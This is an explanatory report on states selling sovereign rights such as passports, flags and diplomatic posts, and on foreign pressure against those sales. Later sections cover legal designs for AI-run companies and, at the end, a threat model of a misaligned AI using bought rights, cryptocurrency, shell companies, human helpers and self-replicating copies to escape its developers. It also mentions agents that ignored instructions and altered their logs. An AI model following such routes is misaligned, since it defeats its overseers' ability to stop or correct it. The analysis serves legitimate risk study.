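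In 2014 Saint Lucia appointed Walid Juffali, a Saudi billionaire, as its representative to the International Maritime Organization in London. When his former wife, Christina Estrada, sought a financial settlement, he claimed immunity. A High Court judge rejected his immunity because he had not carried out any duties. In 2016 the Court of Appeal held that British courts should not question an appointment the government had accepted. But because Juffali lived permanently in Britain, he was immune only for official acts, and Estrada's case went ahead. The appointment might have protected him much better if he had lived abroad. No court found that he had paid for the post.

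An honorary consul, usually a local businessperson who represents a foreign country part-time, has less immunity than a diplomat. It covers only official acts, though the consul's official papers also have some protection. A 2022 investigation by ICIJ and the news organisation ProPublica identified at least 500 current and former honorary consuls who had faced criminal allegations or been involved in controversy.

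Ng Lap Seng, a property developer from Macau, wanted to build a UN conference centre there and bribed John Ashe, Antigua's UN ambassador, to support it. Ashe, who became president of the General Assembly in 2013, submitted an official document to the secretary-general backing the project. An American jury convicted Ng in 2017, and he never built the centre. Ashe, who denied wrongdoing, had died before his own trial.

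### Why can't a micronation buy recognition?

No UN member recognizes any of the best-known micronations, which are private projects that claim to be states. If small states sold recognition to anyone who could pay, some of these projects should have bought it by now.

Roy Bates, a former British army major, occupied an abandoned wartime sea fort off the English coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand in 1967. In 1978 a German court ruled that Sealand was not a state, because an artificial platform is not territory and the people on it were not a real national community. Liberland claims natural land, about seven square kilometres on the Danube that Croatia and Serbia each say belongs to the other. The Czech politician Vít Jedlička proclaimed it a state in 2015, but Croatian police have often kept its supporters out.

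In 2024 Liberland named the cryptocurrency billionaire Justin Sun as its prime minister. Sun had already obtained a real diplomatic post from a small state when he became Grenada's ambassador to the World Trade Organization.

A government that recognised Liberland would annoy Croatia and probably the rest of the EU, which may give that government far more aid than Jedlička could. Nauru, by contrast, had Russia's support when it recognised Abkhazia. Small states also have little reason to make statehood easier to get, since their own status is valuable partly because it is scarce. In 1972 American libertarians declared a republic on the Minerva Reefs in the South Pacific, and Tonga responded by annexing the reefs.

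The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic order that ruled Malta until 1798, has no territory but has diplomatic relations with more than a hundred states. It has kept that status because of its long history and humanitarian work, which a new buyer could not easily acquire.

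## How do other states stop or devalue these sales?

Foreign governments rarely need to change a seller's law, because they can stop accepting the right, and their acceptance is what makes it worth buying. Their main measures differ in whom they hurt, how fast they work and how much they burden the government that uses them.

| Measure | Who loses first | Speed | Cost to the government using it |
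|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a country for weak financial controls | Anyone there who needs a foreign bank | Years | Low |
| Threatening to end visa-free travel | Citizens by birth and by purchase | Months, once the legal power exists | Low |
| Refusing visas | Mostly citizens by birth | Immediate for travellers, uncertain for policy | Fewer visitors and students |
| Getting registries to remove ships | Shipowners | Fast for one ship, slow for a fleet | Diplomatic effort and technical help |
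| Boarding falsely flagged ships | Shipowners and crews | Immediate | Naval operations and a risk of confrontation |

### Banks and blacklists

The OECD's campaign against tax havens relied mostly on public shaming. In June 2000 it named 35 jurisdictions as havens and threatened "defensive measures" against those that refused to reform. The list left out Switzerland and Luxembourg, two OECD members with strict banking secrecy that had abstained from the report on which the campaign was based. In May 2001 the US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew American support for much of the project, saying the United States did not want to dictate other countries' tax rates. The OECD then concentrated on getting havens to share information with foreign tax authorities. Many agreed on condition that rich countries did the same.

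Political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Havens in a Storm* (2006) that the small states won this contest largely by persuasion. They accused the OECD of promoting competition while trying to suppress it, and of exempting its own members. These accusations hurt the OECD because it has little power to punish anyone and depends on its reputation for impartial advice. Sharman may underrate American power, since the OECD's campaign lost much of its force when the United States changed its position. But the havens and their American allies had used the same arguments to lobby Washington.

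The FATF got much further with Nauru because banks did the enforcing. It put Nauru on its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000 and asked its members to take countermeasures in December 2001. A year later the US Treasury named Nauru a "primary money laundering concern", which let it restrict American banks' dealings with Nauru's banks. An offshore bank that can't move dollars has very little to offer its customers. Nauru abolished its offshore banks and the FATF took it off the list in 2005, but even with a country of 12,000 people the process had taken five years.

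Researchers disagree about how much listing harms a country's finances. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimates that being put on the FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Kudrle's *Did blacklisting hurt the tax havens?* (2009) found that earlier lists had no consistent effect on havens' financial business. Both could be right, because the IMF paper covers emerging and developing countries, most of which want ordinary loans and investment. Some of a haven's customers may have chosen it for the secrecy that got it listed, so a listing may not put them off.

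### Europe and visa-free travel

Vanuatu was the first country selling passports to lose visa-free entry to the EU over its programme. The EU suspended the waiver in 2022, according to Times Caribbean's *THE PASSPORT SHOCK*, and removed the country from its visa-free list in December 2024. The suspension at first covered only passports issued since May 2015, when Vanuatu's sales to investors were growing. The EU later extended it to all citizens, including islanders who had no part in the sales.

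At that time the EU needed evidence of a specific problem to suspend visa-free travel. The grounds for suspension included a rise of more than 50% in illegal arrivals and a heightened security risk, according to St Vincent Times' *EU Commission Seeks to Make “Investor Citizenship Schemes” Grounds for Visa-Suspension*. In October 2023 the Commission proposed making the operation of an investor citizenship programme another ground. The change took effect on 30 December 2025.

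Shortly before that, the European Commission stated that running such a programme is "in itself" a ground for suspending a country's waiver. Previously, a government could hope to keep its waiver by hiring better investigators. Under the new rule, the Commission still wants strong vetting, but only until the programmes close.

The revised rules also let the EU put pressure on decision-makers. The Commission explained how they might apply to Georgia over a different dispute. A suspension could start with holders of diplomatic, service and official passports, then extend to the whole population, and the country could eventually lose its visa-free status.

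In a letter dated 25 June 2026, the EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, asked Antigua to end its programme by 1 June 2028. SKNVibes' *EU Reportedly Urges Caribbean CBI States to End Programmes* (2026) reports that he also wanted interim measures by September, including a permanent ban on applicants under EU sanctions. The other four Caribbean sellers received similar letters. They had until 12 November to state their positions. Walker's *Antigua and Barbuda’s CIP remains open as EU phase-out talks continue* reports that the EU could have imposed visa restrictions as early as January 2027 if talks failed.

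Most of them gave way quickly. Antigua told Brunner on 30 October that it would close its programme but wanted until the end of 2030. Saint Kitts announced its closure two weeks later. The Rio Times' *Dominica Defends Passport Sales Amid EU Push* (2026) reports that Dominica was still defending the income and seeking a deal on 11 November. Dominica then announced a closing timetable by the end of the month. Business Standard reports that by early December Grenada's agency had published a Commission proposal with the same end date of January 2030, which the agency said was still under discussion. Only Saint Lucia had announced no date.

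The EU therefore needed more than two years to get the legal power and about five months to get results with it, without suspending anyone's visa-free travel. It gave up fairly little in return. The new end date is 19 months later than the one in Brunner's letter, and people who have already bought citizenship keep it. Holders of more than 100,000 existing passports can still enter Europe without a visa, and the programmes can sell more until early 2029. If the Commission is right about the security risk, much of it will remain for years.

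Saint Kitts is giving up a large source of income. The programme brought in about EC$6.5 billion (US$2.4 billion) between 2008 and 2025, around half of all the cash the federal government collected, according to The Rio Times' *St Kitts to Wind Down Citizenship Sales*. If the country had refused to end the programme, its citizens would have lost their access to Europe. It would also have lost some sales, because many customers buy the passport partly for European travel. In a statement published in full in SKNVibes' *Saint Kitts and Nevis secures 2030 wind-down of its Citizenship by Investment* (2026), the government also said it was protecting its links with the foreign banks that handle card payments, remittances and imports.

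It is less clear who will replace the money. Saint Kitts says it is talking to the Commission about support for geothermal energy and digital projects. Mark Brantley, the premier of Nevis, says the EU offered no help with the transition and calls its original deadline "frankly absurd", according to UA.News' *Saint Kitts and Nevis to wind down citizenship-by-investment programme*. Dominica points to about $122.6 million that the Caribbean Development Bank may provide between 2026 and 2030, which is less than Dominica's citizenship programme raised in 2024 alone.

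### American entry limits

On 1 January 2026, without a long negotiation, the United States stopped issuing most new immigrant, visitor and student visas to citizens of Antigua, Dominica and other countries. President Trump had ordered this in Proclamation 10998, signed in December 2025. Fox News' *US officials sound alarm on 'golden' visas, citing security risks, relaxed requirements* quotes the reasoning that someone from a country under American travel restrictions could buy a second nationality and use the new passport to apply for a US visa.

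The effect on travellers was immediate. American consulates issued 435 business and tourist visas to Antiguans in the first two months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2026, according to Times Caribbean's *U.S. VISITOR VISA ISSUANCES TO ANTIGUA AND BARBUDA FALL TO ZERO*. People with valid visas could still use them. But Times Caribbean's *U.S. VISA SQUEEZE HITS ANTIGUA* (2026) reports that Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, complained that the limits were hurting students and people with relatives in America. He also said that about 80% of the goods Antiguans consume come from the United States, so he has little room to retaliate.

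These limits are poorly targeted at the passport trade. Citizens of the Caribbean states that sell passports already needed visas for the United States, so consular officers could examine each buyer and refuse anyone trying to hide an earlier nationality. A ban on the whole country mostly punishes people born there. It also devalues the passport less than a European suspension of visa-free entry would, because buyers never got visa-free entry to the United States.

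The choice of countries is also hard to explain. The proclamation cited Antigua's historical sale of citizenship without a residency requirement. Browne's government disputes this description of its current programme, and Antigua was the only one of the five sellers that required buyers to visit. Yet Grenada, Saint Kitts and Saint Lucia were left out of the proclamation. Times Caribbean's *ANTIGUANS FEEL THE SQUEEZE AS U.S. TOURIST AND STUDENT VISAS DISAPPEAR* raises the possibility that a dispute over accepting other countries' nationals deported from the United States played a part. This remains speculation, but if a seller can't tell which policy it is being punished for, it can't easily end the punishment by reforming its programme.

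In February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio indicated that Washington would review the restrictions by June. Dominica's prime minister, Roosevelt Skerrit, was still asking for relief in July (Jamaica Observer, *Dominica PM urges US to reconsider visa restriction ‘at soonest opportunity’*, 2026). In August, the Jamaica Gleaner reported that Browne had written to Trump with a similar request (*Antigua and Barbuda seeks US review of visa restrictions and bond programme*, 2026). That month, the administration made permanent a scheme that lets officials demand refundable bonds of $5,000 to $20,000 from some visitors (Abel, *Trump Administration Makes Visa Bond Programme Permanent; Two Caribbean Nations Included*, 2026). Antigua and Dominica are on its list.

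### Taking away the flag

Governments can target shipping measures much more precisely because they can name individual ships. Port inspections and the sanctions on Gabon's registry operator make a poor flag more expensive to use, but a ship removed from a register loses the flag it bought.

Diplomacy with flag states and technical help for their registries have produced some of the best results, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*. Panama and other cooperative registries removed ships, which left owners with fewer and smaller registries to choose from. The pressure has made the trade more expensive but hasn't stopped it. Russia reportedly spent $14 billion to build its shadow fleet, which still carries nearly 70% of the country's seaborne crude and earns an estimated $85 billion a year.

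Ships removed from permissive registries often ended up with no valid flag. More than 300 shadow-fleet tankers moved to fraudulent flags in 2025, often after several earlier flag changes, according to Windward data reported by Shipping Telegraph. Permissive registries had removed many of them under foreign pressure. This made the fleet harder to supervise but easier to stop, because a warship may board a ship that has no nationality.

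RUSI proposes that the FATF could put more pressure on registries by examining how countries screen ships when it evaluates their financial controls. Cameroon, one of the shadow fleet's leading flags, is on the FATF's grey list, so it would have a strong reason to clean up its registry if that helped it get off the list. But the FATF's relevant standards concern UN sanctions related to Iran and North Korea, so they would apply to Russian oil tankers only indirectly.

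A quicker option is for Britain and the EU to publish a list of high-risk registries for banks and insurers. This seems promising given what happened to Nauru. A registry can ignore a diplomatic complaint, but it would find it harder to keep customers whose ships can't get insurance or trade finance.

### Boardings and the move to Russia's flag

The United States and France began a more forceful campaign against falsely flagged ships in December 2025, with British support. RUSI counts Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden among the countries that have boarded and detained at least one shadow-fleet ship. When RUSI wrote in 2026, Britain had repeatedly threatened to act alone in the English Channel but had not detained a ship there.

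In January the US Coast Guard pursued the tanker *Bella 1* across the North Atlantic. The ship changed its name to *Marinera* and claimed the Russian flag. Russia deployed military assets to protect it, but the Americans still boarded it. They and the British argued that a Russian registration could not take effect during a pursuit. The law is less clear than this, because UNCLOS bans changes of flag during a voyage but makes an exception for a real change of registry.

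Later that month, fourteen European coastal states warned that they would treat a ship sailing under two flags as stateless. Owners of falsely flagged tankers had good reason to look for a government that could defend them. Between May 2025 and early 2026, nearly 70 tankers started broadcasting the Russian flag, 40 of them after the boardings began in December.

Windward expected at least 120 more sanctioned tankers to move to Russia's flag within months. That forecast now looks too high, since The Maritime Executive reports that Windward counted only about 60 such moves in the first half of 2026, and RUSI found that the trend slowed steadily after January. Some experts think Russia mainly wanted to protect ships in the Caribbean from the American blockade of Venezuela. Russia also has reasons to limit its ties to the fleet. As the flag state, it would have to answer for a major oil spill,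 and it lobbied hard in 2025 to return to the IMO's governing council.

Ships changed flags 26% less often in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. The fall probably reflects both better controls and better concealment. Some registries had cracked down on frequent changes, and Windward says the risk of seizure pushed owners towards more stable false identities. The IMO's list of false flags also kept growing.

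Moving a tanker to Russia's flag makes it easier to identify but harder to stop. Detaining a stateless tanker is mainly a legal and practical problem for a coast guard, while boarding one that Russia openly protects could start a military confrontation. Naval vessels have already escorted some shadow-fleet ships through the English Channel. A Russian-flagged ship is even less likely to use Western insurance or finance, so Western governments lose two less confrontational ways of influencing its owner.

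### When pressure fails

When other countries stop accepting what a state sells, a powerful patron can make up for the loss. Russia's backing can make Sweden think carefully before sending soldiers aboard an old tanker, even if Sweden doesn't trust the ship. No country offered Nauru's banks comparable protection, and Saint Kitts had no patron that could restore its citizens' visa-free travel to France after the EU withdrew it.

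Pressure also weakens when the governments applying it profit from the same trade or worry about petrol prices. The EU planned to ban all maritime services for Russian crude, but Greece and Malta, which have large shipping industries, resisted an immediate ban. The EU's twentieth sanctions package put the measure on hold until the G7 countries agree on it. After the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz raised fears about energy supplies, Washington issued waivers for Russian oil already on tankers.

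Buyers can also move to another seller. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied what happened after the G20 group of large economies pushed tax havens to sign information-sharing treaties in 2009. A treaty between a haven and a depositor's home country reduced deposits from that country in the haven by about 11%. But much of the money moved to havens that had signed fewer treaties, and the total held in havens stayed roughly the same. Most depositors apparently either moved their money to a haven that had no treaty with their home country or did not respond at all.

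The EU can use its new rule to withdraw visa-free travel from any country that starts selling citizenship, so buyers who want easy travel to Europe will have fewer options. Those who want a refuge or a different tax residence can still go to Turkey, the largest seller. Turkish citizens already need visas for most of the EU, so the EU has no waiver to withdraw. Vanuatu has also continued to sell passports, even though they don't give visa-free access to the EU.

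### The complaint of double standards

The Caribbean governments can accuse the United States as well as Europe of double standards. Trump introduced a $1 million "gold card" in 2025 that promises a path to American citizenship, although only one person had received approval by May 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review. Tax havens have a similar grievance because the United States recently rolled back company-ownership reporting.

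The comparison with the gold card is not very persuasive. The United States would be admitting its customers to its own territory and would bear the consequences of its mistakes. A Caribbean passport's main attraction is often entry to other countries, as Hugh Jorgensen of Transparency International argues. Didacus Jules of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States replies that the programmes are older than the visa agreement with Europe, and that the agreement made them more attractive but was not their basis. That is true of Saint Kitts, which started selling citizenship in 1984, but the programme's age does not oblige Europe to keep admitting its customers without visas.

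The residence permits that several EU countries sell are a much better example of inconsistency. A foreigner who gets one by investing in Greece can usually visit Germany briefly without a German visa, so Greece is also selling access to other countries. EU members can at least negotiate common rules for these permits and have agreed to trust one another's border decisions. Dominica has no vote on those rules, and its citizens can lose visa-free travel because of a programme that few of them profited from directly.

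## Can an AI system control a company?

Every buyer so far has been a person, a company or a government, and an AI system is none of these. The law treats software as property, so an AI system can't own a house or sign a lease in its own name. But if a company had to follow the system's decisions, the system could do both through the company.

Debates about "AI personhood" tend to mix up three arrangements:

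- An AI system is itself a legal person. No country appears to have granted this.
- A company has human owners who let an AI system make its decisions. This is already easy to arrange, because the owners can sign whatever the software recommends. They can also overrule it or switch it off.
- A company has no human owner, and its internal rules bind it to follow the software. Nobody inside the company can overrule it.

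Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. These laws probably don't affect a company that follows software, because the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. A ban on AI control would have to be broader, like a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 that would stop AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

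### A company with no members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already allows a company with no human owner. He begins with Bitcoin, which lets software hold and spend money without a bank account. Software that ran a network of vending machines could collect bitcoin from customers and pay people to restock the machines, but it would need a legal person to rent the sites or sue a supplier.

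Bayern's solution uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose internal rules come mostly from a private contract called the operating agreement. An LLC's owners are its members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as the software determines.
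3. She transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. She withdraws, and the company has no members.

A state can still regulate or dissolve the company, and anyone the company harms can sue it. If nobody answers a lawsuit, the company loses by default, so the founder might put a lawyer on retainer before she leaves. The software therefore doesn't have to be very intelligent, and a simple program that resells cloud storage could run such a company.

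### Would a court accept it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would reject the last step (*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, 2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". He argues that a company without members no longer fits this definition, and that judges would find the result absurd.

Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets some LLCs continue without members. A uniform act that several states have used as a model gives a memberless LLC 90 days before it must dissolve. Bayern reads this deadline as a default that the operating agreement can change. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one.

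Bayern is probably right that an LLC can exist for a while without members, but it is less clear that it can do so indefinitely. Some of the provisions allowing memberless LLCs are meant for "shelf" companies, which agents register in advance and keep until a customer needs one. Bayern acknowledges that a shelf company is different from one that runs itself. A judge could easily accept a gap between owners and still refuse to let a company operate for decades without an owner.

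LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, also calls the memberless reading questionable but accepts another of Bayern's methods. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, as the statutes seem to require, but no human owns either.

A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, each paid a small fee to join. The operating agreement says that 990 of them must approve any new decision, and 20 have agreed in advance to vote no. At most 980 can vote yes, so the software keeps control of the company.

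LoPucki tested whether an ordinary corporation needs a human director. He formed a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate stating that it had no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware's secretary of state accepted the filing, but this is fairly weak evidence of what a court would do, because accepting a certificate does not mean ruling on every clause in it.

Bayern also argues, more practically, that a legal challenge would come late. Suppose a software-run LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, that no human owns the company. Bayern asks what a court would gain by dissolving the company, and who would have the right to request the dissolution. The example is a good reason to leave the sale alone, but it only weakly supports letting the company continue, because a court could dissolve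 it and have someone sell the house and pay the creditors without reversing the original purchase.

No court appears to have ruled on a company built this way.

### Can one government ban it?

Bayern needs only one American state to accept his construction, because the law of a company's home state normally governs its internal affairs wherever it does business. If Virginia allowed a software-run LLC, an Idaho court would generally apply Virginia law to its internal structure.

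LoPucki extends this argument to the whole world and is much more worried about it. A company threatened with a ban can move its registration to another jurisdiction without moving its operations. The software can also form new companies and put copies of itself in charge. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning such companies, so an AI system with a company in each could expect one to survive.

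That is only an average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that all ten jurisdictions adopted the ban would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The chance could be higher, because governments under the same foreign pressure often act together, as the Caribbean passport sellers did.

Governments also have trouble detecting these companies. Many don't know who controls the companies they charter, and the United States has exempted its own companies from reporting their owners. A rule that every company must have a human director would help only a little, because a nominee director may not know or care whether the instructions come from a person. LoPucki notes that the busiest nominee directors have each held more than 4,000 directorships, typically under contracts that require them to follow instructions.

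Finally, LoPucki argues that governments compete to sell charters, so a government that bans software-run companies loses the fees to one that allows them. He concludes that this competition, together with how easily companies can move, makes it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies.

This conclusion seems too strong, because a company also needs acceptance from banks and trading partners. Banks that follow the FATF's standards try to identify the humans who own or control a corporate customer, and if they find none, they identify its senior manager. A company with no humans would have nobody to name, so it would have to hire a nominee, lie or use cryptocurrency instead of banks. Foreign pressure on banks led Nauru to abolish its offshore banking business, and similar pressure could make a software-run company much less useful even if some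 government still chartered it.

Bayern also thinks the ownerless company adds little to what software can already do with one willing human partner. LoPucki disagrees, arguing that a company with no human controller could be more ruthless, easier to copy and harder to deter. It could be harder to deter partly because a government would have no human partner to threaten with jail.

### Laws for software-run organisations

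Several governments have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which people usually vote on proposals with digital tokens. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, then carry out the decisions. Wyoming brought DAOs under its LLC law in 2021, according to *Wyoming’s DAO Statutes* (2023).

The Marshall Islands, the main small-state example, let DAOs register as non-profit entities in February 2022. Winston & Strawn (2022) report that the first was Admiralty LLC. Later that year, the *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (Republic of the Marshall Islands, 2022) let DAOs form as domestic LLCs, including for-profit ones. A private company, MIDAO, oversees the registry, much as a private company runs Liberia's ship registry from Virginia.

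Applicants must tell MIDAO whether their DAO is "member managed" or "algorithmically managed", according to Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home*. The Marshall Islands has therefore recognised management by software in its company law, though this doesn't mean it accepts companies with no humans behind them. The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (Amendment) Act, 2023* added definitions of beneficial owners, registered agents and representative agents. In a non-profit DAO, the beneficial owners have responsibility and voting rights but no financial stake.

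There seems to be no reliable public count of the country's DAO companies, so it is unclear how many have chosen algorithmic management, or whether any use an AI system for it. The laws were designed with smart contracts in mind, which typically follow fixed rules that members can read in advance. But even an AI system's developer may be unable to predict its decisions.

The Bahamas passed a similar law, the *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026*, in March 2026. Under the Act, a registered DAO has a "responsible person". If that person is a company, the Act provides for a human appointee to fill the role. This would make Bayern's cross-owned pair harder to use there, because a chain of companies would still have to lead to a named human.

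### The proposals in Argentina and Delaware

Two governments went further in 2026 by proposing types of company specifically for AI. In May, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. In July, Delaware published a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC.

| | Argentina's bill | Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|
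| Owner | Human shareholders optional | One member, which can be a human or a company |
| Human role | Legal representative and promoter; compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply | No directors, managers or employees required |
| Who may have to pay besides the company | The promoter, without limit, for obligations at formation | The member, if it underfunds the company or uses it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking |
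| Status | Before Congress in July 2026 | Awaits the legislature in January 2027 |

#### Argentina

Argentine law currently has no type of company without persons behind it, according to El Cronista. A bill would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run. But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) finds that even the most autonomous version of this corporation, modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), needs several people. A human representative would have to act whenever the law requires a person's signature. A director who sets up or supervises an AI system would also remain answerable for what it does.

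The draft's general definition of a company is conventional too. Under Article 1 of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), written by Argentina's executive branch, a company exists when "one or more persons" commit to contribute to it. Those persons may be companies, so the definition doesn't guarantee a human owner.

The promoter's unlimited liability covers obligations at formation, so it may do little for someone the company harms five years later. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, would modernise company law while keeping identifiable humans responsible.

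#### Delaware

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the AIC with John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan 2026), the idea builds on a 2023 article in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that the laws of several states don't clearly stop an AI system from running a company. Norm Ai could profit if the plan goes ahead. The state would not tell WHYY, a public broadcaster, whether it was paying the company (*‘Not putting brakes on’*).

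An AIC would operate only in a supervised trial, under conditions described in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken. A committee of state officials would decide which companies to admit. Each company would need a minimum amount of capital and would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. Its software would have to check each planned action against built-in limits and keep a detailed log. AICs could not run banks. Individual trials would generally last up to 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.

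These controls are much tighter than those a Delaware LLC faces today. Requiring a member would not by itself guarantee a human owner, because the member could be a company, including one of Bayern's cross-owned pair. The admission committee would have to ask who controlled that company.

The log could be a weak safeguard. Fasken cites recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and altered records, and asks how officials could trust a log that the agent may be able to change. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's AI sandbox subcommittee, replies that those agents escaped from technical test environments, whereas the state is proposing a legal framework with human oversight. He is right that these differ, but officials would still need reliable records to supervise the companies.

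Supporters argue that AI-run business is coming anyway and will otherwise move offshore, where Americans can't regulate it. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the AIC "a solution in search of a problem". Delaware also has a financial motive. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. It also reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has cited possible income from AICs as part of the rationale for them. Texas and Nevada have been taking some of Delaware's customers.

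Neither Argentina, with more than 45 million people, nor Delaware, a US state, is a microstate. But Delaware depends on company charters about as heavily as the five Caribbean passport sellers depended on citizenship sales in 2023, and it has a similar reason to offer what competitors don't.

### Who pays when an AI-run company does harm?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that Argentina's plan would remove the accountable human from a company's decisions. President Javier Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari answered that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire, The Next Web reports.

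Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026) that if AI-run businesses are riskier, their victims have more need of a named company with assets they can claim. He also pointed out that the Dutch government had delegated powers to the Dutch company, including the power to use military force and make treaties. An ordinary company has no such powers, and a court can dissolve it.

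Milei's reply about the Dutch company is persuasive for a company that has only a charter. His argument about victims depends on what would happen without the new company. A named company is better for victims than an anonymous program with no assets. But if a person or an established firm would otherwise have run the software and been liable for its mistakes, a thinly funded new company could leave victims worse off.

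The two also disagree about deterrence. Harari says an AI can't go to prison and may therefore be reckless, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei finds this contradictory and thinks AI firms will probably be more cautious than humans. But bankruptcy ends the company, and the software can keep operating through another one. LoPucki expects an algorithm to value its survival only when survival helps it reach some other goal. Whether bankruptcy deters an algorithm would therefore depend on its goals and on how easily it could start again.

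Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His argument counts more against making an AI system a legal person than against letting one manage a company. Governments grant companies legal personhood because it is useful for business, and doing so doesn't imply that the software managing a company deserves rights.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank gives the most useful analysis of the costs, in a paper whose abstract appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum 2026). Zucca starts from the fact that AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create. Suppose an owner has $1 million in a business that could cause a $5 million accident. If she splits the business equally among ten companies, the victims of an accident at one of them can claim only $100,000. Zucca concludes that requiring each company to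 hold a minimum amount of capital does little to stop this, because even a very small company still gives the owner most of the protection from liability.

Another problem is that many companies may use the same AI model. Imagine 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a given year. If the risks are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set its prices to match. If all the risk comes from one shared defect, the average is the same, but the insurer might get no claims for many years and then 1,000 at once, which it may be unable to pay.

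Ordinary solvency rules may not fix this. Insurance regulators often require companies to hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. A company could meet that standard without holding any capital against a disaster expected once in 300 years, so the rule would give it little reason to prevent one.

Zucca proposes adding up liability across companies under common control, which requires officials to know who controls each company. Delaware's draft, as Fasken describes it, relies on capital in each company, though the admission committee could limit how many companies one owner ran. Zucca would also make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. If two companies own each other and no human controls them, the developer may be the only party with money to pay.

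## Would bought legal protection help a misaligned AI?

There is no documented case of an AI system buying a sovereign right for its own purposes, or trying to, so the question of whether it would help a misaligned AI has to be answered by analogy with human buyers. No government is known to have offered an AI this kind of protection either. Argentina and Delaware have proposed companies that AI systems could run, but both proposals include human supervision.

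Most of the harm AI agents have done so far has more ordinary causes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds reported incidents offline. The system reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. In most of the incidents with real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. An AI that seeks legal protection from its developers is a much more speculative danger, though possibly a larger one.

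### What the AI would need

To keep running without its developers, an AI system acting against them would need money and computing power, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and it would have to adapt when people tried to stop it. It would also need human help with physical tasks and signatures, and enough time to arrange all this before someone intervened.

| Need | What a bought right could add | What might do the job more cheaply |
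|---|---|---|
| Money | A company that can hold a bank account and sue customers | Cryptocurrency, or an ordinary company |
| Computing power | A government that refuses to seize servers on its soil | Computing power rented or taken elsewhere |
| Human help | Passports or official posts for helpers | Contractors who don't know who is paying them |
| Time | Legal delays before a seizure | Staying undetected |

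Money is probably the need that a sovereign right helps with least. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, so software can use one without a verified identity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) treats acquiring cryptocurrency as virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. That is slightly exaggerated, since many landlords and equipment suppliers want a bank transfer. An AI would need a company to make those payments, but an ordinary shell company would do, and one costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

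More expensive rights would use up money that could keep the AI running. Qu and his co-authors cite one system that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $8,760 a year. The $200,000 minimum donation for a Caribbean passport would pay for almost 23 years of running that system. A more capable AI would cost far more to run, but it would still have to decide whether a passport for a human helper was worth the lost computing time.

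It is unclear whether an AI could earn that much honestly. In a 2025 test, leading agents successfully completed 2.5% of freelance projects. AI systems have improved quickly since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Computing power is harder to get, because it comes from machines that belong to someone. Qu and colleagues call this a choke point: an AI with plenty of money still stops if its hosting company closes its account. To avoid this, it would have to run copies in several places and start new ones faster than people removed the old ones:

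rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

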